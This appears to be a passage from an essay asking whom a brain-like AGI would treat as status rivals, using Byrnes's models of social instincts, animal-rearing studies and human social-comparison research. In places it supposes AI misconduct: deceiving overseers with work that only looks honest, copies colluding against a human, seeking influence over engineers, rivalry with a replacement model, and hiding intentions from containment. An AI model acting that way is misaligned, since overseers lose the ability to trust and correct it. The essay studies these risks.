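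Human detectors reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about many of the cases in between. Someone may regard bees as little machines until his friends start to care about them, and then find that he cares too. The reverse can also happen. Byrnes thinks we are constantly deciding, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that we lean towards whichever feels better.

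If an AGI worked like this, its programmers could not determine how it viewed humans just by getting the detectors right at the start. The bee example suggests that the AGI might take its view of humans from those it admired. If it admired other AIs, and they regarded people as little machines, it might come to do the same.

Byrnes discusses these errors mainly as threats to sympathy, but their effects on status are mixed. An AI that failed to count humans as peers would not envy them or need to outrank them, which is what people hope for when they imagine AIs competing only with each other. However, it would also lack the sympathy that was supposed to protect humans, so it would have no innate reason to care what happened to them. Both the good and the bad reactions disappear when D is 0, because D multiplies the whole reward in the formula.

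Designers might prefer an AI that sympathised with humans but did not compete with them. People can feel this way about some animals, such as when they sympathise with an elephant without comparing their status with its own. Sympathy and envy both begin with detecting another being, so detection alone can't produce this attitude. The designers would have to leave out the envy circuit or make it respond to fewer things than the sympathy circuit does.

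An AI with a crude face detector and a wish for approval might count too many things as peers, and get some satisfaction from pictures of smiling faces or from simulated admirers that it could produce by the million. This would be another case of the teddy bear error. Byrnes has wondered whether humans will make much the same mistake and end up addicted to flattering digital friends.

### Choosing the audience

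Programmers could write better detectors than evolution produced. Byrnes suggests ordinary machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn to sort images or sounds into categories. He says adequate detectors of human speech surely exist already. He would tune an AGI to care about people and not directly about animals, and rely on people's own wish to see animals treated well.

The classifiers could also pick out individuals. The AGI would talk to live humans and solve problems for them, and when they said "great!", a video classifier would determine whose praise counted. Parents have no such control, and Byrnes remarks that they can only watch helplessly when their teenagers come to admire the worst people.

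He proposes copying the innate detectors and letting learning extend them, but the extension is hard to control. If the AGI learned to value the approval of one engineer, it might come to value anything that reminded it of her, including another AI that spoke in her voice. In text, the AGI could have difficulty telling her from a machine.

Byrnes describes a general dilemma about when to stop training an AGI's gut reactions. If programmers keep correcting the reactions, new technology will eventually create cases in which their labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop, the world and the AGI's understanding of it will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. In peer detection, an AGI with a fixed idea of a person might not know how to classify a human with a brain implant, while an AGI that kept learning might gradually come to regard its fellow machines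 as the real people. Goslings stop learning early, and will follow a boot for weeks if they see it at the right hour after hatching.

Even if programmers chose the AGI's audience perfectly, Byrnes's worry about Hugh would remain. Hugh is the man whose approval the AGI learns to seek, and he sometimes approves of work that only looks honest. Programmers can decide that Hugh's opinion matters, but not which of his tastes the AGI will learn to satisfy. Byrnes considers letting the AGI learn honest ways of pleasing Hugh and stopping the training before it discovers dishonest ones, but he doubts that it would learn them in that order. A system that learns by prediction learns early how it comes across to other people, because that affects what they do next.

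Wanting Hugh's approval is an example of what Byrnes calls the *person-first* route to pride. He illustrates it with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs. On the *desire-first* route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he meets someone else who is excited about wine, some of his excitement about wine carries over to his feelings about that person, and he begins to admire them. He can then take pride in being the sort of man such people would admire.

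Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for an AGI. He would give it an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling people. He believes he became scrupulous about honesty this way himself, and admits he may be fond of the idea because it is familiar. The pessimist in his imaginary dialogue calls it a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan". Byrnes would still have real people approve of the AGI's work, since it should be sharing its insights with them, and he wants to balance that motive against the others.

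The desire-first route may weaken the programmers' control over whom an AGI wants to impress, though Byrnes does not draw this conclusion. Bob's love of wine leads him to admire people who know about wine, whoever they are. An AGI that loved understanding might, in the same way, admire whoever understood the most, which could soon be another AI. It would then be honest by temperament but care more about impressing machines than people.

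Part of Byrnes's account suggests otherwise. He thinks enthusiasts enjoy sharing their interests partly because they imagine, or half-feel, that others are as excited as they are. He describes an eight-year-old who begged an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game. The adult watched, said he still didn't care and walked off, and the boy beamed and thanked him. An AGI like that boy would keep explaining things to humans whether or not it found them impressive. Byrnes used to call this feeling of shared excitement a mistaken belief about other minds, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards thinking the feeling comes from overlap between thoughts, which might survive at high intelligence, but he is unsure about the details.

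### Would instincts formed among AIs extend to humans?

Programmers could run something like evolution instead of writing the detectors themselves. Many AGIs would live together in a simulated world, and an outer program would keep the reward functions that worked best. Byrnes considered this in an online exchange. He supposed that AGIs of similar power that gained from cooperating would develop social instincts, perhaps quite unlike ours, and that these would rely on a messy collection of cues to recognise another AGI. If programmers then used the same reward function to train an AGI among humans, it might treat the humans as members of its own group, members of another group, or things to which social instincts do not apply. Byrnes said he had no idea which, and thought it impossible to say in advance.

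His critic in the exchange expected the instincts to carry over. If an AGI grew up in simulations with realistic humans, like those video games are moving towards, it would be strange if it failed to recognise real humans as thinking beings, since people readily see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects. To exclude real humans, the AGI would need an oddly specific ability to tell them from simulated ones, as well as confidence that it had left the simulation.

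Byrnes and his critic were partly discussing different simulations, since Byrnes's contained only AGIs and his critic's contained simulated people. The critic's argument is strong when the simulation contains people, because the cues that pick out a simulated human would mostly pick out a real one too. It is weaker when the simulation contains only AGIs. Recognising that something has a mind is also different from having social instincts towards it. Byrnes had already mentioned the people who run factory farms, who presumably know that pigs can feel but don't treat them as companions.

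This stemmed from a disagreement about how much of human social life is innate. The critic thought that curiosity, a general wish for power over one's surroundings and a few simple emotions would be enough to produce status-seeking. Byrnes thought that evolution supplied most of our motives, though learning supplied most of our intelligence. The critic's position resembles the view of the brain that Jacob Cannell named the "universal learning machine" in 2015. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes contrasts that view with the theory that evolution built separate abilities for language, social relations and so on.

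If the critic is right about status, peer detection matters less than Byrnes thinks. An AI that sought status only because it was useful would seek it from whoever could help or hinder the AI, and it could identify them without a face detector. It would stop seeking status from humans once they could no longer help or hinder it.

Another reader raised a different objection with Byrnes, which was that our kindness seems to fade as other creatures become less like us. Most people feel a great deal for other humans, less for apes, even less for the mammals we farm by the billion, and almost nothing for microbes. If the underlying instinct is to be nice to others in proportion to how similar they are to us, an AGI with a faithful copy of it would be nice to other AGIs, but might care as little about humans as we do about microbes. To avoid this, programmers would have to redirect the instinct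 from its usual object to something very different and much weaker, and no human example shows that this is possible.

Byrnes denied that the instinct depends on similarity to oneself. Dogs can be nice to humans and goats, which do not look, sound or smell like dogs, and a dog probably has no clear idea of what it is. People are fond of elephants because of their faces and the way they move. On his account, the instinct responds to whatever triggers its detectors, and in an AGI these could be anything. He thought it would be straightforward to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

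This is a good answer if recognition depends mostly on the detectors. The elephant is no more like us on the inside than many animals we ignore. But Byrnes's account also includes learning, friendship and a sense of what is at stake, and any of these could make similarity matter again. AIs that worked together all day would have more chances to help one another, and Byrnes suspects that we come to see someone as a friend partly because good things happen when they are around. An AGI might therefore find humans appealing, as we find kittens, but respect only the AIs it works with.

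People who love kittens do not usually care what kittens think of their work. Similarly, an AGI that found humans adorable might protect them and enjoy their affection without wanting their esteem or feeling any rivalry. This could be fairly safe for humans, though undignified. Their safety would depend on the AGI's affection lasting and on its ideas about what is good for them.

Byrnes also worried that adult social emotions might develop only after a great many conversations with real people, at human speed, which would make them slow and expensive to train. If some good and bad drives are inseparable, as he feared, an AGI that programmers had taught to treat humans as people might also be able to envy them.

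### Copies

An AI could also meet another running copy of itself. Human instincts evolved without any such case, because no human has ever met a copy of themselves. Identical twins come closest, but they do not share memories.

Under Byrnes's mechanism, the AI would want its copy's approval only if the copy set off the detectors. If these responded only to human faces and voices, a copy that communicated by sending data might not register as a person. If they responded to anything that held a conversation, the copy would register as one.

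The AI would probably see a copy of itself as a different person. In Byrnes's scheme, the brain treats a feeling as someone else's when attention has shifted from its own body to another individual. A copy's feelings would reach the AI from outside, like anyone else's, even if the two had shared every memory until a few hours earlier. Engineers could change this by connecting the copies so that each received the others' internal signals, or by giving them all the same reward.

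Suppose a company starts a thousand copies of an AGI at nine o'clock, and by noon the chief engineer has praised one of them for a proof. If the other 999 regard it as themselves, they can be as proud as if each had written it. If they regard it as kin, they may be pleased for it and enjoy some reflected glory, as the violinist did when her brother won a swimming medal. If they regard it as a rival, they are in Beth's position when Alice's email reaches the chief executive first. They have the same abilities as the winner and wanted the same person's approval, so they can't tell themselves that it had an unfair advantage. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so the copies would grow less alike every hour.

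*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world of ems, which are software emulations of particular people's brains. Ems would have human minds, and so presumably human status instincts, which makes them a closer comparison than most imagined AIs. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects clan members to trust each other more than relatives do today, because each has a good idea of how the others think, and clans to become important units of social and economic life. Ordinary humans live at the edges of this world, mostly in retirement.

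If Hanson is right, much of the competition for standing might take place between clans. Members of the same clan would still have a reason to compete, because employers would want more copies of whichever member had done best. *The Age of Em* is an untested forecast based on present-day social science.

What would count as a copy of an existing AI system is not obvious. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen colony in Utah with tens of thousands of trunks growing from one root system. Whether Pando is one tree or many depends on why one is asking. An AI system's "self" could likewise be a single conversation, the trained network behind thousands of conversations, or the character the network presents to users.

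An AI with a status drive would have different rivals depending on what it identified with. If it identified with one conversation, it could compete with other conversations running on the same network. If it identified with the network, those conversations would be parts of itself, and its rivals might include the newer model the company was training to replace it. If it identified with the character, it could regard the newer model as its own future, as long as the company kept the character the same.

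How programmers reward an AI would probably influence which of these it settled on. If they rewarded each copy only for the praise it earned itself, the copies would have a reason to compete with one another. They would have a reason to take each other's side if all of them were rewarded for what any one achieved, and a human who disagreed with one copy might then find the other copies siding against her.

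## Animals raised to treat humans as their own kind

Some farm animals grow up with people instead of with their own kind, which lets researchers see whether upbringing affects whom an animal treats as a rival. Cattle are useful for this because they compete for rank, as Raussi (2005) reviews in *Group management of young dairy cattle in relation to animal behaviour*. Young calves only play at fighting, and the outcome has no consequences. After puberty they butt and threaten each other in earnest until each pair has settled which animal gives way. From then on, a threat is usually enough to make the lower-ranking animal back off, with its head low and turned aside. This rank is based on dominance, not prestige, and high-ranking cows get the best places to lie down.

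### Hereford bulls

In 1990 Edward Price, an animal scientist at UC Davis, and S. J. R. Wallach published an experiment on Herefords, a beef breed. They fed some bull calves by hand and kept them physically apart from other cattle until they were seven months old, while other bull calves lived in groups. At 19 months, the isolated bulls were aggressive towards their handlers. According to Raussi, the bulls raised in groups never attacked a handler and made fewer threats.

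In *Safe Handling of Large Animals (Cattle and Horses)* (2006), the livestock specialist Temple Grandin reports that 75% of the individually reared bulls threatened handlers, while only one of 1,000 bulls raised by their mothers attacked. These figures don't show how much isolation increased the danger, because one is for threats and the other is for attacks. Grandin also doesn't say how many bulls were reared individually, so the 75% could be only a few animals.

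She thinks the bulls were confused about who their rivals were. *Preventing Bull Accidents* says that a young bull needs to challenge the top bull in the herd when he matures, at about two years old. A bull that has grown up alone "thinks he is a person", so he treats the people around him as his herd and tries to dominate them. A bull that grew up with cattle will usually challenge another bull instead. If she is right, handlers are in danger because the bull raised alone has included them in his reference group.

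Grandin writes that a dog may accept its owner as the leader of the pack, which she considers safe, but a bull may see his owner as a herdmate. Whether an animal that takes a person for one of its own is dangerous therefore depends partly on the rank it gives that person.

The experiment found that isolation makes bulls more aggressive towards people, but it did not test what the bulls took people to be. Grandin's remark that such a bull thinks he is a person goes furthest beyond the evidence, since a bull could mistake a handler for another bull without having any idea what he himself is.

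Price and Wallach had a different explanation, which Raussi also reports. They proposed that calves in a group learn from their scuffles how to submit and when to limit their aggression, and that the isolated calves never had the chance. The alternative Raussi gives is that bulls see people as social partners.

If Grandin is right, the danger from an AI would come from its counting humans as peers. If Price and Wallach are right, the danger would come from its never having had to give way, so an AI that had won every contest since the start of its training might be dangerous whether or not it saw humans as peers.

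The other evidence is mixed. Isolation also changes how cattle deal with each other, which supports Price and Wallach. In *Effects of group-rearing or partial isolation on later social behaviour of calves*, some calves spent eight months in pens where they could see other calves but not mix with them. When all the calves were later put together, the isolated ones spent more time alone, and almost all the group-reared calves outranked them. But if the isolated calves had simply never learned to back down, one might expect them to have won more often.

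Raussi cites an experiment in which a stockperson hand-fed or stroked lambs that were growing up alone. When the person left or came back, the lambs reacted as other lambs do when they lose or rejoin their flock. This suggests that a person can become a social partner to a farm animal, though it shows attachment, not rivalry. People were only partial substitutes for other animals. In Raussi's own experiments, regular friendly contact with a stockperson did not make up for a calf's lack of other calves.

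A more direct test would put a bull raised in isolation within reach of both a handler and another bull. He should challenge either one if he has only failed to learn restraint, but should challenge the handler more readily if he sees people as his herd.

Grandin also cites the bad reputation of dairy bulls, which attack people more than beef bulls do. Farmers usually feed dairy calves from a bucket and leave beef calves with their mothers. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because dairy and beef cattle also differ in breeding. *Human–Animal Interactions with Bos taurus Cattle and Their Impacts on On-Farm Safety*, a systematic review, confirms that most bull attacks are by dairy breeds, but also reports that farmers see differences in temperament between breeds. Price and Wallach avoided this problem by using only Herefords.

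### Llamas and alpacas

Many llama and alpaca owners similarly believe that a male can imprint on the people who bottle-feed or pet him when he is young, and then attack people when he matures. This is called "berserk male syndrome". Windschnurer, Eibl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Alpaca and llama behaviour during handling and its associations with caretaker attitudes* that this is not a scientific term. A llama breeder coined it for animals that approached people without hesitation and, in extreme cases, rammed them with their chests. Some advisers recommend waiting until the age of ten months to start halter training.

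Ball, Way and colleagues (2015), in *Survey-Based Examination of Demographics, Potential Causes and Treatments of Aberrant Behavior Syndrome*, asked owners and veterinarians about their latest case of the syndrome. Of the 28 people who replied, 22 had seen a case. The animals became aggressive between the ages of one and three, more often toward humans than toward other animals. Of the 22 animals, 17 were intact males, four were castrated males and one was female. Owners chose to put down 15 of them.

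The evidence so far fits imprinting, but most of the animals had grown up with their own mothers. The survey also found no obvious link with how often people handled them when they were young.

This does not refute the story, because the survey had no comparison group of well-behaved llamas. Most llamas presumably grow up with their mothers, so most violent llamas could have too, even if bottle-feeding were very risky. Suppose, for example, that people bottle-feed 5% of males and that these make up 30% of the violent ones. Most violent males would then have been raised by their mothers, but a bottle-fed male would be about eight times as likely as another male to become violent. The survey does show that a llama can become dangerous without a human foster parent.

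Friendly contact with people also seems to do no harm by itself. Windschnurer and colleagues observed 116 llamas and alpacas on 20 Austrian holdings. Among the 12 owners who raised young animals, those who stroked them more in the first weeks of life later had more animals that walked on a lead without balking. The sample is small, and an animal that walks well on a lead might still attack someone. But Windschnurer and colleagues also cite a study of cattle in which regular contact with people in the first three months prevented aggression. They conclude that harmful imprinting is more likely when people raise an animal by hand without any of its own kind, as Price and Wallach did.

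### Lambs raised with goats

Sheep and goats allow a cleaner test of whether upbringing determines which species an animal regards as its own. In *Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, Price and Tomlinson (1979) took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth. They paired 15 of the lambs with 15 of the kids and, as controls, gave each of the rest a companion of its own species. Each pair lived out of sight of the others.

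At about eight months, the researchers released the animals one at a time into a pasture with six male goats in one pen and six rams in another. Nearly all clearly preferred one group. Lambs raised with a kid spent more time near the goats than the control lambs did, and kids raised with a lamb spent more time near the rams than the control kids did.

The animals lived together for five weeks and then only with their own species. Price and Tomlinson concluded that about 60 to 90 days with only their own species was enough to reverse the preference.

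Factors other than upbringing also affected which species an animal preferred. Three of the eleven control sheep in the first test preferred the goats, although they had never met one. The goats called, paced and reared up on the fence when a newcomer arrived, while the sheep mostly ignored it. Attachment to an individual could also outweigh a preference for a species. When the researchers released some of the pairs together, the partners stayed close together, even though in most of these pairs the two had preferred opposite pens when tested alone.

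Nearly twenty years later, Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, had goats foster newborn lambs and sheep foster newborn kids. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*. The animals lived in mixed groups, so they also met their own species. As adults, the males strongly preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species. The females had a similar but weaker preference. Faces were important to both sexes, which fits Byrnes's idea that learning builds on innate detectors.

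The effect was much harder to reverse in males. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that cross-fostered males' preferences had hardly changed after three years of living only with their own species. Under the same conditions, females came to prefer mates of their own species within one to two years, though they kept some interest in the company of females of their foster species.

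Price and Tomlinson's animals may have changed so much faster than Kendrick's because they had grown up with a companion of the other species, whereas Kendrick's had a mother. Kendrick and colleagues believe that the bond with the mother makes the preference last. The tests also differed, since Price and Tomlinson measured time spent near other males and Kendrick's group studied preferences for females. Sex cannot explain the faster change, because Price and Tomlinson's animals were all male.

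None of this directly measures rivalry. Price and Tomlinson printed a photograph of a goat-reared sheep fighting a goat, but one fight doesn't show whom the sheep generally fought. In the 2001 paper, fostering changed how the animals played and groomed, while aggression, climbing and calls remained typical of their own species. So upbringing changed whose company the animals sought but not how they fought. Similarly, copied instincts could determine how an AI competed, and training could determine whom it competed with.

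### Comparing the animals with an AI

An AI trained almost entirely on human material would get nearly all its examples of rivalry, pride and defeat from humans. If upbringing affected its choice of rivals, it could rank itself against humans despite being very different from them.

Bulls challenge people who are far weaker than they are, though Festinger's similarity hypothesis might seem to rule this out. BeefTalk, a column on cattle farming, describes the contest as an animal of at least 2,000 pounds against a person of about 160. The bull may not know how uneven the contest is, since Grandin observes that most cattle never realise they have grown big enough to knock over a fence. The handler also decides where the bull goes and when he eats, and so might well look like the top bull. Engineers who supervised an AI far more capable than themselves could be in a similar position.

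The animals also suggest that attachment can survive without much rivalry. Grandin advises farmers to castrate an orphan bull calf or put him with a nurse cow, and says that steers (castrated males) can safely live alone. In the sheep and goats, castration within two days of birth only slightly weakened the social preference for the foster species. Comparing different species is speculative. And if some good and bad drives are inseparable, as Byrnes fears, engineers might not be able to remove an AI's rivalry without also removing good drives.

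Farmers can also raise a bull with other cattle. The nearest equivalent for AIs would be to train them together so that they competed with each other. This may have a drawback, since calves that lived in pairs in Raussi's experiments were less ready to approach people than calves that lived alone. However, friendly contact with a stockperson made both groups less afraid of people and easier to handle, so calves did not have to grow up alone to get used to humans.

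The comparison fails in other ways. A calf lives with people, who feed it and push it around, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. Some of that text is about AI, so a model can learn that it is a machine, but no one can tell a bull what species it is. No one has established that AI systems have a sensitive period, an early stage when experience has unusually lasting effects. Even in sheep and goats, a preference could reverse within three months or last more than three years, depending on how the animals were raised and tested. These results can't predict whether later training would change an AI's choice of rivals.

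Bulls are also stronger than people but not cleverer. Before attacking, a bull usually turns sideways to show how big he is, which gives a person time to back away. Grandin tells dairies to get rid of any mature bull that charges. A superhuman AI could conceal its intentions until it was ready to act, and it would probably understand how people were trying to contain it. Even with bulls, Grandin says no pasture fence is strong enough to hold one that has learned to break fences.

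## Whom people compare themselves with, including machines

Researchers can ask people, unlike animals, whom they regard as rivals, though the answers are not always accurate. They can also offer people a choice of comparisons, or tell them how they rank and see whether this changes their opinion of themselves.

### Looking up and looking down

Gerber, Wheeler and Suls (2018), in *A social comparison theory meta-analysis 60+ years on*, pooled more than six decades of experiments, including some on whom people choose to compare themselves with. In a typical one, people take a test and then pick whose score to see. When the choice was between someone better and someone worse, people strongly preferred the better one, as long as nothing had threatened their self-esteem. Even after a threat, picking someone worse did not become the dominant choice. Preferences were less clear when people could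 also pick someone at about their own level.

This finding counts against the idea that a superhuman AI with human instincts would spend its time looking down on humans. It would look for someone better, and no human would be better in ability. The finding also weakens the suggestion, based on Hakmiller's 1966 experiment, that an AI that kept losing to other AIs would turn to humans for comfort. Some people compare themselves with someone doing worse after a blow to their pride, but people generally don't.

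The AI might still look up to humans in other respects, such as the authority of the engineers who could switch it off.

In other experiments in the meta-analysis, the experimenters chose the comparison and measured how people felt afterwards. By far the most common result was contrast, in which people think less of themselves after comparing themselves with someone better and more of themselves after a comparison with someone worse. Experiments with a control group found effects of about the same size in both directions. So an AI that worked beside humans might enjoy being better than them even if it hadn't sought the comparison.

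People don't seem to seek out this enjoyment very much. Gerber and colleagues discuss why people choose to look up when it will probably make them feel worse. Perhaps people want to learn or improve. That motive could not lead a superhuman AI to compare its ability with anyone's if nobody were above it. The AI would then have to look down or not compare itself at all. An experiment that always offers someone better can't show which of those two options people would choose.

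A wide gap may not prevent the reaction either. Gerber and colleagues found contrast in experiments that first led people to think about how they differed from the other person. *The Local Dominance Effect in Self-Evaluation* (Zell and Alicke, 2010) describes a 1995 experiment in which people kept comparing their performance with another student's even when they knew that the student had an obvious advantage or disadvantage. It also describes an experiment in which people subliminally prompted with Albert Einstein rated their own intelligence lower than people prompted with a clown, although few participants can have regarded Einstein as a rival.

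These results suggest that the similarity hypothesis predicts whom people choose to compare themselves with better than it predicts whom they react to. Someone who would never choose to measure himself against Einstein can still feel stupid when reminded of him. An AI might likewise have no interest in human performance and still feel pleased whenever a user made a mistake.

### Brain scans of people who are ahead

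Neuroscientists have looked for this pleasure in the brain. In 2007 Klaus Fliessbach and colleagues scanned people who learned their own payment and someone else's, using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to *P2 Manifests Subjective Evaluation of Reward Processing Under Social Comparison*, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, depended on how the two payments compared. Several other groups confirmed the finding with slightly different experiments. In a later study, *Social comparison modulates the neural responses to regret and subsequent risk-taking behavior*, activity in the same region fell sharply when people did worse than others.

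The pattern also seems to hold for status. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, found that being ahead of someone in either money or status was associated with activity in the right striatum. Being behind was associated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, part of a region that researchers link to losses.

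If these findings are right, comparison may affect the brain's reward signal. This matters for brain-like AGI, which would learn to seek whatever its reward function rewarded. But the scans are of adults, so they can't show whether the response is innate or learned, and a programmer would copy it only if it were innate. The striatum is also active when people form habits or learn which actions bring rewards, so activity there doesn't prove that they feel pleasure.

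The scans also provide little evidence about reference groups. The experimenters chose whose payment each participant would see, and they chose another human being. Participants did not have the option of ignoring that payment on the grounds that the other person was irrelevant to them.

### A few people nearby outweigh a crowd

In the formula for weighing rivals, eight billion people could together matter a great deal even if each mattered very little. Experiments suggest that humans give a few people nearby more weight than a large number elsewhere, rather than adding everyone up. Zell and Alicke call this *local dominance*.

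In a 2002 experiment by Buckingham and Alicke, students took a fake test of their ability to detect lies. The experimenters then told each student whether their score beat that of one other student, who was secretly working for the experimenters, and whether it beat the average of more than 500 earlier participants. The comparison with the single student changed how students rated their own ability, but the comparison with the average did not.

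People might have ignored the average because it was vague, so Zell and Alicke gave exact ranks in a later experiment. Students learned that they had come first or last in a small group, and how they ranked among more than 1,000 previous test-takers. Those who were first in their group but at the 32nd percentile overall rated themselves higher than those who were last in their group but at the 84th percentile.

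In another experiment, published in 2010, experimenters divided ten people in a room into two groups of five. They told some people that they had come fifth out of ten but last in their group, and others that they had come sixth out of ten but first in their group. Those told they were sixth rated their ability higher than those told they were fifth.

The students knew that a larger group was more informative, but they still reacted to their rank in the small one. When Zell and Alicke asked people whether they would rather know their rank in a group of five or their rank among 1,500 earlier participants, about 80% chose the larger sample. A superhuman AI would presumably understand the statistics too, but a copied instinct might still react the same way.

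The effect does not depend on belonging to the same group. Students at Ohio University learned how they had done against ten students at Iowa State University and against about 500 students at their own. The comparison with the ten had more influence on how they rated themselves. If an AI's instincts worked like this, a handful of humans it dealt with could matter more to its opinion of itself than thousands of AIs it knew only from a table of test scores. If it spent its days exchanging messages with other AIs instead, those AIs could matter more than humans in general.

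The larger group regained its influence when people had no smaller one to consider. People who received only the general information reacted to it about as strongly as others reacted to local information. In two sets of studies that Zell and Alicke cite, comparisons with people in general had a larger effect than comparisons with one person. People in these experiments behaved roughly as though the weights in the formula had to add up to a fixed total, so an AI that had defeated its last rival might start to care how it compared with humanity.

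General information about how others performed can also make people less curious about their peers. Schurtz (2020) gave students their exam grades and told only some of them the class average. Those who did not know the average were more interested in comparing themselves with their peers. A second, laboratory study had a similar result. An AI with detailed records of how it performed against everyone might therefore not seek local comparisons, though it could still react to those it encountered.

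The basic finding seems fairly solid. Rozgonjuk's *The local dominance effect* repeated part of Zell and Alicke's work with 144 female students and again found that local information dominated. Studies in more than 35 countries have found that students of equal ability think less of themselves at a school full of excellent students than at a weaker one.

But the people in these experiments were all students, and the differences between them were far smaller than the gap between a human and a superhuman AI. The experiments also measured how people felt about themselves, not whether they wanted to keep others below them.

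Zell and Alicke offer two explanations for local dominance. One is that people evolved in small groups, where it was useful to know how they would fare against the other members. The other is that children grow up comparing themselves with a few siblings and classmates. If the first explanation is right, a programmer who copied human instincts might also copy the effect. If the second is right, the effect would depend on who was around the AI while it was learning, as it did with Price and Tomlinson's lambs.

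### Respect at work and money next door

Local standing also matters for happiness. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) compared socioeconomic status, based on income and sometimes education, with the respect and admiration people have in groups they meet face to face.

The first study covered 80 students in 12 college groups, such as sororities. Members rated how much they respected one another, and the researchers combined these ratings with members' views of their own standing and the number of leadership posts they had held. This measure of respect predicted how happy the students were with a standardised coefficient of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for family income relative to others in the group. A survey of 315 Americans found a similar difference, even after accounting for extraversion.

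In an experiment with 228 people, some compared themselves with people who had no respect or influence in any of their groups, and others with people who had a great deal. The first group then reported greater well-being than the second. When the comparison was about money, education and job status instead, well-being did not differ between those who compared themselves with people at the bottom and those who compared themselves with people at the top. A fourth study followed 116 business students from just before graduation until nine months later, when most had moved into a workplace. Their well-being rose or fell with the respect they had in their new group.

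Respect comes from an audience, so these studies are better evidence of whose esteem people want than of whom they want to beat. An AI with a similar drive might care most about its standing among those it dealt with every day, who could be engineers or other AIs. In the survey, people enjoyed respect partly because it made them feel accepted and partly because it made them feel powerful. An AI might enjoy its engineers' respect for the same reasons, and enjoying the feeling of power could give it a motive to seek more influence over them than they intended.

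Money does matter when the comparison is local enough. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' answers about their happiness with average earnings where they lived. Of two people with the same income, the one with higher-earning neighbours tended to be less happy. Interviewers followed 8,944 people in couples for six years between 1987 and 1994, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Luttmer (2005)*. But Luttmer chose neighbours as the comparison group, so the study doesn't show whom people would have said they compare themselves with.

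*Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) used a survey from 2006 and 2007 that asked about 19,000 working people in 18 European countries whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own. Colleagues were the most common answer (36.3%), followed by friends (14.9%), others (7.1%) and family members (5.8%). Another 35.9% said they didn't compare.

The last figure is probably too high, since people may not like to admit to envy. Of those who said in answer to a separate question that comparing incomes was not important at all, 16% still named their colleagues as the people they would compare themselves with. Even so, Hyman's few subjects who claimed to compare themselves with nobody no longer seem so unusual.

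Clark and Senik found that people tended to compare themselves with those they spent time with. People who worked longer hours attached more importance to comparisons, particularly with colleagues, and those who often met others socially were more likely to name friends. People who watched more than an hour of television a day compared themselves more with "others", so television seems to count as company. The causation could also run the other way, with people seeking out those whose incomes already interested them, but an interest in colleagues' pay seems unlikely to increase someone's contracted hours.

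Many self-employed people have no colleagues, which makes them useful for thinking about the lone agent. They rated comparison as less important than employees did, by more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 6. In Clark and Senik's estimates, the odds of comparing with nobody instead of with colleagues were about 3.6 times as high for the self-employed as for employees, and the odds of naming friends instead of colleagues were about 2.6 times as high. So when the usual reference group is missing, some people seem to find a substitute and others seem to stop comparing. But people who dislike comparison might also be more likely to work for themselves, which would produce the same pattern.

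### Losing a job to a machine

These comparisons were all with other people. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, studied how people react when the superior performer is a machine. They ran 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

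In the basic version of the study, people read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Workplace Insight (2019) reports that 67% of outside observers preferred the human replacements. When people imagined that their own job was at stake, only 40% preferred to be replaced by a human. The researchers found a similar pattern in people who had recently lost their jobs.

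Their explanation is that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing to a machine threatens their self-worth less. People did rate robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements, but when they thought about their own job, the injury to their pride mattered more. Fuchs suggested that employees' representatives might resist automation less than outsourcing.

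There are two possible reasons why people compare themselves less with machines. They might see a machine as the wrong kind of thing to compete with, as a mountain was for Hume's horse, or they might think that a robot's obvious advantages explain its success, so that losing to one says little about their own talent. One of the results favours the second reason. Being replaced by a human who relied on artificial intelligence was also less threatening than being replaced by one who did not. The replacement who relied on it was still human but had an obvious advantage.

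An AI that compared itself only with its own kind would ignore humans whatever they did, but one that considered each side's advantages would find it harder to dismiss a human who beat it, because the human would have won with less computing power and a slower mind. It might still blame the loss on another AI if the human had used one.

Most of this evidence comes from imagined scenarios, and in 2019 few people had worked beside a machine that could write a good report or argue with them about it. People who work beside such a machine may find it harder not to compare themselves with it.

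### Chess and Go

Chess players have had longer than most people to get used to superior machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on an ordinary laptop can now beat anyone alive. The best chess engines are rated about 3,600 on their own lists, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but if they were, Carlsen at his best could expect to score less than 2% of the available points against such an engine.

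The International Chess Federation ranks only humans, and players still compete as hard for the human title as they did before engines came. Players use engines to prepare openings and check their games afterwards, and commentators use them to tell the audience who is winning. In Kelley's terms, engines give players norms about what good chess is, but players measure their rank against other people. Engines also provide something close to the objective test that Festinger thought people preferred, yet players still want to beat one another.

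Kasparov, by contrast, suggested after losing to Deep Blue in 1997 that humans had secretly helped the machine. He had beaten an earlier version the year before and lost the second match by a single point, so the two were close in strength. The similarity hypothesis would explain why the rivalry was bitter then and why hardly anyone feels rivalry with chess computers now.

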